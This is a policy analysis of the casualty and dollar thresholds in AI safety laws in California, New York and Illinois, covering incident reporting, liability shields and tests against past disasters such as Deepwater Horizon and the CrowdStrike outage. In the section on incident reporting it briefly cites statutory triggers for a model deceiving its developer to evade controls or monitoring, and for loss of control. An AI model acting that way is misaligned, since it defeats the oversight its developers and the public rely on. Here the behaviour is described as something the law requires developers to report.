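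The figure matters more to employees who want to report a danger. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who fears an accident that could kill 30 people doesn't meet that condition. She may still be protected if she reports that the company broke the act, or under California's general whistleblower law, but she would need legal advice to know. A threshold of 50 deaths looks too high for this purpose, because employees have to estimate a death toll before deciding whether to speak.

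### Reporting starts at a single injury

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.
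- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

Only the last of these depends directly on the severity threshold, and its wording is ambiguous. On the most natural reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties has materialised only when there are more than 50 casualties. But if an attack that could have killed hundreds kills ten because a valve jams, one could argue that the risk materialised and did less harm than it might have.

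The two injury triggers set a very low bar for injury and do not cover property damage. They refer to "bodily injury" without the word "serious", so if a developer lost control of a model and it broke a technician's finger, the developer would have to report it. If the model instead wiped out $900 million of other companies' data and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also used deception of the kind described above. The same condition would apply to the invented break-ins at three companies, and an agent that gets out through a software flaw has not obviously deceived anyone.

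In California's law, only the whistleblower chapter's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights that results in damage to or loss of property. But that chapter governs how companies treat employees and doesn't widen what a company has to report.

The first version of New York's act would have covered more near misses. The law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists triggers that included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of model weights and the critical failure of a safety control. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, provided they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's four triggers instead, which leave out many of these near misses.

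The reporting deadlines also differ. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it in California, and 72 hours in New York. The 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a decision about whether one did. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

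SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer has a duty to report but faces no fine under the act if it fails to.

Fifty casualties would be nearly useless as the only trigger for a reporting duty, because state officials will hear about a disaster of that size from hospitals and the news long before a 15-day deadline expires. They are much less likely to hear about a model that injured one person after its developer lost control of it, and a report of that incident could help them prevent something worse. Reporting it also does the company little harm, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state publishes only anonymised totals.

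### Reasonable care under SB 1047

SB 1047 attached a heavier duty to its figure. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling a critical harm, and the attorney general could have sued those that didn't. The newsletter Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls liability for catastrophic harm SB 1047's most controversial provision.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an early version of the bill, cites the Civil Code section under which people in California already owe one another ordinary care. That duty has no minimum number of victims, so one person injured by a carelessly made product can sue its maker. Developers were therefore already responsible for harms below the $500 million in SB 1047. That figure marked the harms grave enough for the state to enforce care itself, without waiting for a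 victim to sue.

The state could also go to court before the damage reached the figure. The developers' duty covered critical harms, but the attorney general could seek penalties once a breach had caused any death, bodily harm or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that ignored an obvious risk of mass poisoning could have faced a penalty after one death.

A duty of reasonable care partly makes up for a badly chosen figure, because it requires more precautions against greater harms. A court would expect less of a developer guarding against a $500 million loss than of one guarding against a pandemic. But while a developer can check whether it has published a plan, it can't be sure that its testing was reasonable until a judge or jury decides, perhaps years later. The same figure therefore burdens developers more under a duty of care than under a planning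 duty, so they had grounds for wanting it higher.

SB 53 has no such duty, but it does not change ordinary negligence law. A clause near the end of the act adds its duties to those under other laws and preserves existing rights and remedies. Victims can therefore sue on the same terms as before, whether a disaster causes 12 casualties or 1,200.

### A shield in Illinois

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on February 4, 2026. Its definition of critical harm closely follows New York's first version, with the same thresholds of 100 casualties or $1 billion and a similar list of weapons and autonomous crimes.

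Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable" for such harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that had published both would no longer be liable for ordinary carelessness, the usual ground for an injury claim.

This produces a strange result at the threshold. Suppose a carelessly tested model helps someone release a nerve agent that kills or seriously injures 99 people and damages little property. The victims can sue the developer for negligence. If the nerve agent kills or seriously injures one more person, none of the 100 can, as long as the developer has the required documents.

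Cutting SB 3444's casualty figure from 100 to 51, as New York did with its own, would have extended the bill's protection to disasters with 51 to 99 casualties. Developers would also have switched sides in other disputes about wording. Under SB 53's single-incident rule, a developer benefits if a court splits a string of attacks into many small ones. Under SB 3444, which had no such rule, a developer's lawyers would have wanted to add up as many victims as they could.

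The conditions were also easy to meet:

- The developer had to follow its safety protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so neglecting it afterwards would not clearly have cost the company its protection.
- It could skip both documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.
- Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework counted as compliance in Illinois. A company that already followed SB 53 might have received the shield without doing anything new.

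*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law typically disregards the state of mind of whoever caused the harm when an activity is highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

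There is a case for limiting developers' liability. A single billion-dollar judgment could bankrupt a small developer, and fear of one might keep useful models off the market. OpenAI said SB 3444's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. But the bill had no compensation fund or insurance requirement, so victims would have borne the cost of a disaster. A legislature could instead cap what developers pay, which would protect them from ruin and still leave victims with some compensation.

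OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, and the bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, opposed it. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, cited a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence about this bill because the group commissioned it and the question, as Wisor described it, left out the conditions a developer had to meet to be exempt.

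In May OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the bill's "liability safe harbor" and had not addressed that provision when it testified in support of the bill. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which didn't require any developer to publish a safety protocol. Publication was only a condition for getting the safe harbor, so without that provision the bill would have had almost no content left to support.

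The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists the bill's last step on May 22, when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee without a floor vote after extending the deadline several times. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which follows the California and New York model and adds compulsory outside audits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 and that the House approved it 110 to 0. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a name easily confused with that of SB 3444.

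SB 315 doesn't give private citizens a new right to sue, but it isn't a liability shield, because it doesn't affect victims' existing rights to sue. SB 3444 would have taken away a right to sue that victims already had.

### When a duty is worth its cost

A simple rule shows why one figure can't suit every duty. A duty pays when

p × r × L > c

Here p is the probability of the harmful event if nobody acts, r is the share of that risk the duty removes, L is the loss if the event happens, and c is the cost of the duty. The break-even loss, c / (p × r), is the smallest L that justifies the duty. Judge Learned Hand gave American courts a similar formula in 1947, which weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the injury it would prevent.

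Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a safety plan costs $5 million and lowers the chance of an event from 5% to 4%. The plan is worth its cost if the event would cause more than $500 million in losses.

Suppose that halting a model's release costs $5 billion in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Officials would presumably order a halt only on strong evidence, so assume that the catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening without a halt and that a halt removes 90% of that risk. Even then, the halt is worth its cost only if the catastrophe would cause more than about $6.2 billion in losses.

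With these inputs, a $1 billion threshold is too high for the plan because it leaves out events between $500 million and $1 billion, for which the plan would be worth its cost. The same threshold is too low for the halt, which at exactly $1 billion would cost $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $810 million.

| Duty | Cost | Probability of event | Share of risk removed | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
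| Plan | $5 million | 5% | 20% | $500 million |
| Plan, with strong evidence of danger | $5 million | 90% | 20% | About $28 million |
| Halt, with strong evidence of danger | $5 billion | 90% | 90% | About $6.2 billion |
| Halt, without it | $5 billion | 5% | 90% | About $111 billion |

Without the strong evidence, the potential loss must be 18 times as large for the halt to break even. A law that gave officials blocking power, which was in dispute in October 2026, would therefore need a test of probability as well as a figure for severity. SB 1047 had a probability test, though a vague one, in the phrase "unreasonable risk".

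The figure for requiring a plan could reasonably be lower than $500 million. A whole plan costs $5 million, but a company that already has one for billion-dollar disasters might extend it to smaller ones for $500,000. With the same probability and effectiveness, the extension is worth its cost for disasters that would cause more than $50 million in losses. This is the relevant comparison for a legislature considering lowering an existing threshold, and it favours a low figure for planning.

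To apply the rule to casualties, one also has to put a price on preventing a death, which a later section does.

The rule treats a dollar of delayed sales as equal to a dollar of permanent loss, even though a company can resume a halted release and deaths are irreversible. For a disaster that a society could not recover from, a loss smaller than the break-even figure would justify a halt.

The rule also needs a value for p, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. If the true probability in the first example could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, the plan's break-even loss ranges from $5 billion down to $250 million. The statutory $1 billion lies within that range, so two people who accept the rule and every other number could still disagree about whether the threshold is too high.

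The rule includes everyone's losses, while a company deciding on its own will mostly count what it expects to pay. If it expects to bear a tenth of the damage, the $5 million plan is worth it to the company only for disasters above $5 billion. That gap is a good reason to make planning compulsory. SB 3444 would have widened it, since a careless developer with the right documents would have expected to pay victims nothing for harms above the threshold.

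The halt removes 90% of the risk only if no rival releases a similar model. If rivals would release one, and the halt removes just 30% of the risk, the break-even loss rises to about $18.5 billion.

### The developers' own figures

The companies' voluntary safety policies have used much larger figures than the law. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. Both editions predate SB 53, and the companies revise these policies often.

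If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, these figures are about 39 times the statutory casualty threshold and 200 times the financial one. A company could easily have a policy that addresses pandemics thoroughly but barely covers a poisoning that kills 200 people. SB 53 requires a plan for both, so a developer can't comply by publishing an old policy that covers only events with thousands of deaths.

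The difference is less contradictory than it looks, because the companies' policies use their figures for costlier decisions about when to hold a model back or add expensive safeguards. In the example above, a $5 billion halt that removes 90% of the risk of a $200 billion disaster is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above about 2.8%. For a $1 billion disaster, the halt would cost more than it saved even if the disaster were certain.

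SB 53 allows both figures in one document, since a developer's capability thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A company could assess every risk above 50 casualties, as the law requires, and keep its strictest measures for risks to thousands of people. It would have to say clearly which figure governs which decision, or a reader might assume that the company will hold back any model that poses a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, which the act does not require.

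Day-to-day testing may rarely involve either figure. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a model reached the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. This criterion concerns what the model can do, so the test result is the same whether the plan's casualty threshold is 50 or 5,000.

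## Testing the figures on past technological disasters

None of the disasters in this section involved a frontier model, so none would count under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They still show how much destruction it takes to exceed 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, if the laws' listed pathways are ignored.

Neither law explains how to count casualties or damage, so a test needs some rules. Casualties here include people who died in an evacuation that the disaster forced, but not deaths that researchers infer only from statistics. Damage includes destroyed property and the cost of cleaning up pollution, but not fines, lost business or compensation for deaths and injuries. Each choice is debatable, and some change the result.

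The figures for Deepwater Horizon and the Boeing 737 MAX come mainly from official investigations and company accounts. Most of the others are rounded, widely reported totals. They are good enough for sorting the disasters, but several are disputed.

| Disaster | Deaths and serious injuries | Damage and cleanup | Exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | About 30 dead within months; over 100 more with radiation sickness | Many billions | Both |
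| Piper Alpha oil platform fire, 1988 | 167 dead | Over $1 billion | Both |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | About 60 patients dead in the evacuation | Over $100 billion | Both |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Thousands dead | Small | Casualties only |
| Ethiopian Airlines Flight 409, 2010 | 90 dead | One aircraft | Casualties only |
| Rana Plaza factory collapse, 2013 | Over 1,100 dead | One building | Casualties only |
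| Lion Air Flight 610, 2018 | 189 dead | One aircraft | Casualties only |
| Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, 2019 | 157 dead | One aircraft | Casualties only |
| Washington air collision, 2025 | 67 dead | Two aircraft | Casualties only |
| Air India Flight 171, 2025 | 260 dead | One aircraft and some buildings | Casualties only |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | None | About $1.7 billion | Dollars only |
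| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | None | Over $2 billion | Dollars only |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 dead, 17 seriously injured | About $23 billion | Dollars only |
| Baltimore bridge collapse, 2024 | 6 dead | Over $4 billion | Dollars only |
| Therac-25 radiation overdoses, 1985–87 | 6 patients, in separate incidents | Negligible | Neither |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Few direct deaths | Mostly lost business | Neither |
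| East Palestine train derailment, 2023 | None | About $800 million | Neither |
| Morandi Bridge collapse, 2018 | 43 dead, about 16 injured | Under $1 billion | Unclear |

### What each figure catches

Of the 17 disasters with a clear result, 14 exceed at least one of the two figures, but only three exceed both. If the laws required both more than 50 casualties and more than a billion dollars in damage, instead of either one, the definition would exclude Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon.

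Seven disasters meet only the casualty figure, and four meet only the dollar figure. But five of those seven are plane crashes that killed many people and destroyed little property. Without the crashes, the casualty figure adds only Bhopal and Rana Plaza, fewer than the dollar figure adds.

A law with only a dollar figure would not have covered Bhopal or Rana Plaza. Those disasters happened in India and Bangladesh, while all four of the disasters that exceed only the dollar figure happened in or just off the United States. Property is worth more in a rich country, so it takes less physical destruction to lose a billion dollars of it. A billion dollars could have replaced Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building, many times over. After Bhopal, often called the worst industrial accident in history, the chemical company Union Carbide paid a settlement of $470 million, which was for the dead and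 injured rather than for property.

The fifty-death figure misses large disasters that kill few people or none. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, where half a reactor core melted, or in the grounding of the Exxon Valdez. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP pays the $61.2 billion price for 2010 Gulf oil spill* puts Exxon's total costs for that spill at $4.3 billion, about half of it for the cleanup. Six road workers died when a ship brought down the Baltimore bridge, and Maryland expects to pay more than $4 billion to replace it. Part of that is for a better bridge than the old one, but even the state's first estimate was well over $1 billion.

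Neither figure measures how many people lose their homes or essential services, such as the more than 100,000 who had to leave the area around Fukushima or the about 50 million who lost power in the 2003 blackout.

### Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig about 50 miles off Louisiana. On April 20, 2010, its crew was preparing to plug a well called Macondo and leave it for later production. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) explains that the cement at the bottom of the well was faulty, but staff from BP, which operated the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, misread a pressure test and thought the cement was sound. The crew then removed the heavy drilling mud holding back the oil and gas. These rose through the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed, then reached the rig and exploded. The rig sank,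 and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

The explosion killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, for a total of 28 casualties, 23 short of the 51 that the laws require. The injury count is uncertain because it includes only the people who went straight to hospital. Others sought treatment in the following weeks, and in December 2014 Transocean still had 63 injury claims pending. If 40 of those claims were for serious injuries, each to a different person, the disaster would exceed the casualty figure too. That is possible, but people also sue over lesser injuries.

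BP's costs from the Deepwater Horizon spill kept growing for years. BP's *Annual Financial Report* recorded charges of $40.9 billion for 2010. Claims Journal (2016) put the final cost at $61.6 billion, but BP's total charges had reached $65.8 billion before tax by the end of 2017.

Much of that money was not for damaged property. BP's largest item was $41.8 billion for litigation and claims, including large sums for businesses that had lost income. Of the $20.8 billion settlement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*, $11.4 billion was either a penalty or compensation for the economic losses of state and local governments.

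The total that counts toward the billion depends on what a court would accept as damage to property:

| What is counted | Approximate total |
|---|---|
| The rig and the lost oil | $0.9 billion |
| Plus damage to natural resources | $9 billion |
| Plus the spill response | $23 billion |
| All of BP's charges, including fines and lost business | $65.8 billion |

Transocean had insured the Deepwater Horizon rig for $560 million. The Chemical Safety Board puts the release at a reported 4 million barrels of oil and gas, worth about $320 million at $80 a barrel. On the narrowest count, which includes only these two losses, the total is $880 million. An event that the attorney general called "the worst environmental disaster in American history" would therefore fall $120 million short of the billion-dollar threshold.

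A court would probably count more damage than that. Oil washed up on more than 1,300 miles of shoreline, and damage of less than $100,000 a mile would bring the total to $1 billion. The settlement also included $8.1 billion to restore wetlands, fish, birds and other natural resources. Public beaches are property, even if a lawyer could argue that wild sea turtles are not. Deepwater Horizon therefore exceeds the dollar figure on any reasonable reading, by a few times to more than twenty times depending on what is counted.

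A much higher estimate of the environmental harm is less useful for this purpose. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes a study that asked people what they would pay to prevent a similar spill. The average answer was $153 in extra taxes, according to WorkBoat, and multiplying that by the number of households, about 112 million, gave the total. A court applying the definition would probably not use this figure, because it measures willingness to pay rather than lost property. The method does capture what the Gulf is worth to people who will never visit it, which is relevant to how bad a disaster is.

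The fifty-death figure can also be applied sooner than the billion-dollar one. After Deepwater Horizon, the number of dead was known within days, while BP was still revising its costs more than seven years later. The delay made no practical difference in that case because the damage was so large, but for a disaster that cost close to a billion dollars, it might take years to learn whether it had exceeded the figure.

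### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model that had been in passenger service for less than two years.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces both crashes partly to MCAS, new flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion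 Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, until the pilots could no longer recover. The staff also blamed Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, its lack of openness and poor federal oversight.

Each crash killed more than three times the casualty figure, so the single-incident rule does not change the result, although it easily could have. If the same software had brought down two aircraft with 40 people on each, one design fault would have killed 80 people and neither crash would have counted. Manufacturers copy a software fault into every unit they sell, so it tends to do harm in separate places at separate times. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses at several hospitals over about two years.

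A weakness of the single-incident rule for AI is that millions of people can use the same model, so one fault could cause many separate incidents. A court could treat the fault as the incident, though that would stretch the ordinary meaning of the word.

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. The same sensor fault set off MCAS on a flight to Jakarta, but a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the part of the tail that the software was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them. Nobody was hurt on the earlier flight, so it counts as zero on both figures.

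The costs to Boeing were enormous, but they hardly count toward the billion. Fortune (2020) reported that the grounding of the MAX would cost the company more than $18 billion. The total has three main parts, according to Aviation Week's *BOEING*:

- $8.3 billion, after insurance, in concessions to airlines and other customers
- $6.3 billion in additional production costs
- $4 billion in expected costs from suspending production and slowly restarting it, which Boeing (2020) planned to record mostly that year

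Boeing's costs from the two crashes were all lost business or extra expense. The destroyed property was mainly the two aircraft, which had a list price of roughly $120 million each, though airlines usually pay much less. Each crash therefore falls far below the billion-dollar figure, even though together they cost Boeing more than 18 times that amount.

If commercial losses did count, someone would have to decide which crash caused them. Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, but largely because it resembled the first. An even split would give each crash about $9.3 billion, well above the billion-dollar figure. What counts as property matters much more here than whether the threshold is one billion dollars or five.

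### One casualty either way

Two American plane crashes each caused exactly 50 casualties, one fewer than needed to meet the laws' threshold. Comair Flight 5191 killed 49 people in Kentucky in 2006 and seriously injured the only survivor. Colgan Air Flight 3407 killed 50 people near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, and the few other injuries were minor.

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed while landing in San Francisco in 2013, killed three people and seriously injured 49, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes. Because the laws give a death and a serious injury equal weight, the total of 52 exceeds the figure of fifty. The Buffalo crash does not exceed it, although it killed 47 more people and most people would surely consider it worse.

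The result for San Francisco also depends on the agency's broad definition of a serious injury. It includes any broken bone, except simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose, and any injury that keeps someone in hospital for more than 48 hours. If only life-threatening injuries counted, the crash would be well below the figure. For Deepwater Horizon, the Chemical Safety Board used a different test, immediate hospitalisation. California and New York could remove much of this uncertainty by adopting the aviation definition, which investigators already know how to apply.

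The Morandi Bridge collapse in Genoa, Italy, is the only disaster in the table that can't be classified without such a definition. It killed 43 people and injured about 16, so it exceeds the casualty figure if at least eight of the injuries were serious. Chernobyl's result also depends on the injured, since only about 30 people died in the first few months. The five plane crashes in the table each killed more than 50 people, so injuries don't affect their results.

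Disasters of this size are rare in a single country but not worldwide. No American airline had a crash that exceeded the casualty figure between November 2001 and January 2025, but one or two passenger aircraft crashes worldwide exceed it in most years. The global rate is the better comparison for a widely used AI model because the definition in SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, does not limit where the victims are.

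### If the figures were 100 casualties or $500 million

The next table applies New York's original 100 casualties and SB 1047's $500 million to the 17 disasters with a clear result.

| Figures | Exceed the casualty figure | Exceed the dollar figure | Exceed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 casualties, $1 billion | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 100 casualties, $1 billion | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 50 casualties, $500 million | 10 | 8 | 15 |
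| 100 casualties, $500 million | 7 | 8 | 13 |

Raising the casualty threshold to 100 excludes two disasters, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 409 and the Washington collision. Fukushima also falls below 100 but still counts because of the damage it caused. The higher threshold would also exclude a crash like that of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which killed 62 people in Indonesia in 2021. In this sample, then, lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 mainly adds plane crashes of moderate size.

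Lowering the dollar figure to $500 million adds only the derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, where a freight train spilled toxic chemicals. It also makes it clearer that Deepwater Horizon qualifies, because the rig alone was worth more than that.

The changes are small because most of these disasters are far from both figures. A factory collapse that kills 1,100 people qualifies whether the threshold is 50 deaths or 100, and the loss of a single aircraft falls below the damage threshold whether it is $1 billion or $500 million. Changing the rules for counting has about as much effect as changing the figures. Excluding cleanup costs would remove Three Mile Island and probably the Exxon Valdez, as many disasters as the higher casualty figure removes.

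### Old prices and late deaths

These 18 disasters are famous, and most are famous because they were so destructive. That 14 of them exceed one of the figures therefore doesn't show what share of all accidents would. A random sample of refinery fires, derailments and building collapses would contain mostly events that exceed neither. Comparing how often the disasters exceed each figure is only slightly more reliable, since adding five plane crashes or five oil spills to the list would skew the result.

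The costs are also not adjusted for inflation, which makes older disasters look cheaper than they were. American prices have risen more than fourfold since 1979, so a billion dollars today is worth less than $250 million in 1979 dollars. The reactor destroyed at Three Mile Island had cost about $700 million, so the accident far exceeds the billion-dollar threshold in today's money, even without the cleanup.

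Bhopal exceeds the casualty figure on every estimate of its death toll, from about 3,800 to more than 15,000. Chernobyl does too if radiation sickness counts as a serious injury, even though projections of its eventual cancer deaths vary more widely. In 2005, a United Nations-backed group suggested up to 4,000 such deaths among the people most exposed.

Fukushima is harder because the death toll depends on which deaths are attributed to the accident. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death to radiation. About 60 patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and care homes, and local authorities later linked more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its long aftermath. The laws require only that a model "materially contribute" to a death, which favours including evacuation deaths, but a court might hesitate to count someone who died of illness in temporary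 housing three years later.

The 2003 blackout is the disaster most affected by how deaths and losses are counted, since it could exceed neither figure or both. A software bug had disabled an alarm system in an Ohio control room, so operators didn't realise that power lines were going out of service. Researchers later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City during the blackout, but nobody can say which deaths these were. An official American and Canadian task force put the cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Most of that was lost output, which counts only if a business that can't operate has lost property.

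## Testing the billion-dollar figure on the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines lost systems they depended on. The outage destroyed almost nothing physical, and most of the losses were in working time and business. That makes it a harder test than an oil spill or a bridge collapse for a threshold that counts only property damage.

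### How the update crashed the computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Its main program, the sensor, relies on small files that describe what to look for, and CrowdStrike can send out new files without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor and one of these files.

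In February 2024 the company added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months, because every file before July 19 accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The company's 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there. The July 19 file required a specific value, so the sensor looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

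A checking tool had passed the file because the tool was also designed for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike then sent the file to its customers all at once. A trial on a small group would probably have exposed the fault. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Falcon loads early in the Windows startup, so many computers crashed again whenever they restarted. Technicians had to repair them by hand. By July 29 about 99% of the sensors were back online.

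Falcon contains AI models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty file as "configuration data" and separate from them. The outage would therefore not count under SB 53 even if those models were large enough to be frontier models.

### The total was probably well over a billion dollars

The best-known estimate comes from Parametrix, which sells insurance against computer outages. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The outage disrupted about a quarter of them and cost each an average of $44 million. Health companies lost the most, $1.9 billion, followed by banks with $1.1 billion and six airlines with about $860 million.

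Parametrix published these figures five days after the outage, so they come from a model rather than companies' accounts. The model combined Parametrix's monitoring of about 6,000 technology firms with its records of earlier outages and the losses they caused. It left out smaller companies, foreign companies and governments. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) says the estimate also excludes knock-on losses at firms that relied on the affected companies.

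The $5.4 billion estimate may be too high. Parametrix benefits if companies fear outages, and some of the lost business was only delayed or went to a competitor, as when a shopper came back the next day or a passenger switched airlines. But even ignoring every loss outside the Fortune 500, the total would fall below a billion dollars only if the estimate were more than five times too high.

Claims by two airlines make such a large error unlikely. Delta Air Lines said it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). United Airlines is claiming on an insurance policy that would pay out in full only if its losses reached about $105 million. Together, the claims total roughly $600 million, which is consistent with Parametrix's estimate of $860 million for six airlines. However, both airlines are seeking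 compensation, which gives them a reason to overstate their losses, and CrowdStrike has blamed Delta's unusually slow recovery on the airline's own systems.

Estimates of insured losses are much less useful here. Parametrix's range of $540 million to $1.08 billion is 10% to 20% of its estimate of total losses, the share that insurers had typically covered. Gorelick (2024) reported ranges of about $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, both of which also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. A regulator who looked only at insured losses couldn't tell whether the outage had passed the threshold, because large companies bear so much of the risk themselves.

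The single-incident rule is easy to apply in this case because CrowdStrike released one file on one morning. It is hard to see how a court could divide that into separate events.

### Harm to patients

The outage might also have exceeded the casualty figure, because it hit so many hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of disruption by scanning hospitals' internet addresses. They were already doing this every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare July 19 with the two weeks before and after.

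Researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. They examined 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 were directly related to patient care, including systems for viewing scans, reading health records and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% of the outages lasted more than two days.

The study measured whether computers responded to scans from outside and did not track what happened to patients. The researchers did not confirm the disruptions with clinicians, and staff may have kept some systems working in ways the scans could not detect. Some disruptions may have had another cause, since Microsoft's Azure cloud had failed in the central United States the day before. The timing still points strongly to CrowdStrike, because one of the two scans found 128 failures in hospitals' record systems on July 19, compared with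 an average of six a day beforehand.

One death or serious injury at one in fifteen affected hospitals would have passed the casualty threshold. Finding out whether this happened would take patient records from before, during and after the outage, and even a clear rise in deaths might not show which patients died because of the outage. A law with a casualty threshold is therefore likely to miss harm from software that makes care slightly worse in hundreds of places.

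### Is a lost sale lost property?

Neither legislature settled whether lost business counts as lost property. New York's definition is only "tangible or intangible property", as reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Delta told investors in August 2024 that the outage had cost it about $380 million in revenue, mainly refunds and compensation to passengers, and $170 million in extra expenses, such as hotel rooms and crew costs. It saved about $50 million on fuel. Hardly any of the loss came from repairing or replacing Delta's property.

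The ordinary meaning of the words supports counting only damaged property, since a company owns its computers and data but not the sales it hasn't yet made. The California Legislature also dropped an earlier reference to "rights in money" from the bill, which supports the same reading. Insurers, too, usually treat property damage and business interruption as different kinds of loss. In 2024 the highest courts of California and New York both sided with insurers that had refused to cover income lost in the pandemic, ruling that the businesses' premises had suffered no physical loss or damage. But those policies required "direct physical" loss, and neither AI law uses those words.

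The case for counting lost business relies on the reference to intangible property and the exclusion of falls in equity value (in New York's law, New York State Senate, *Section 1423 Loss of equity*, 2026). If the definition covered only broken objects and wiped data, there would arguably be no need to exclude a purely financial loss. Others can reply that a share is itself property, so the exclusion has a purpose even on that narrow reading.

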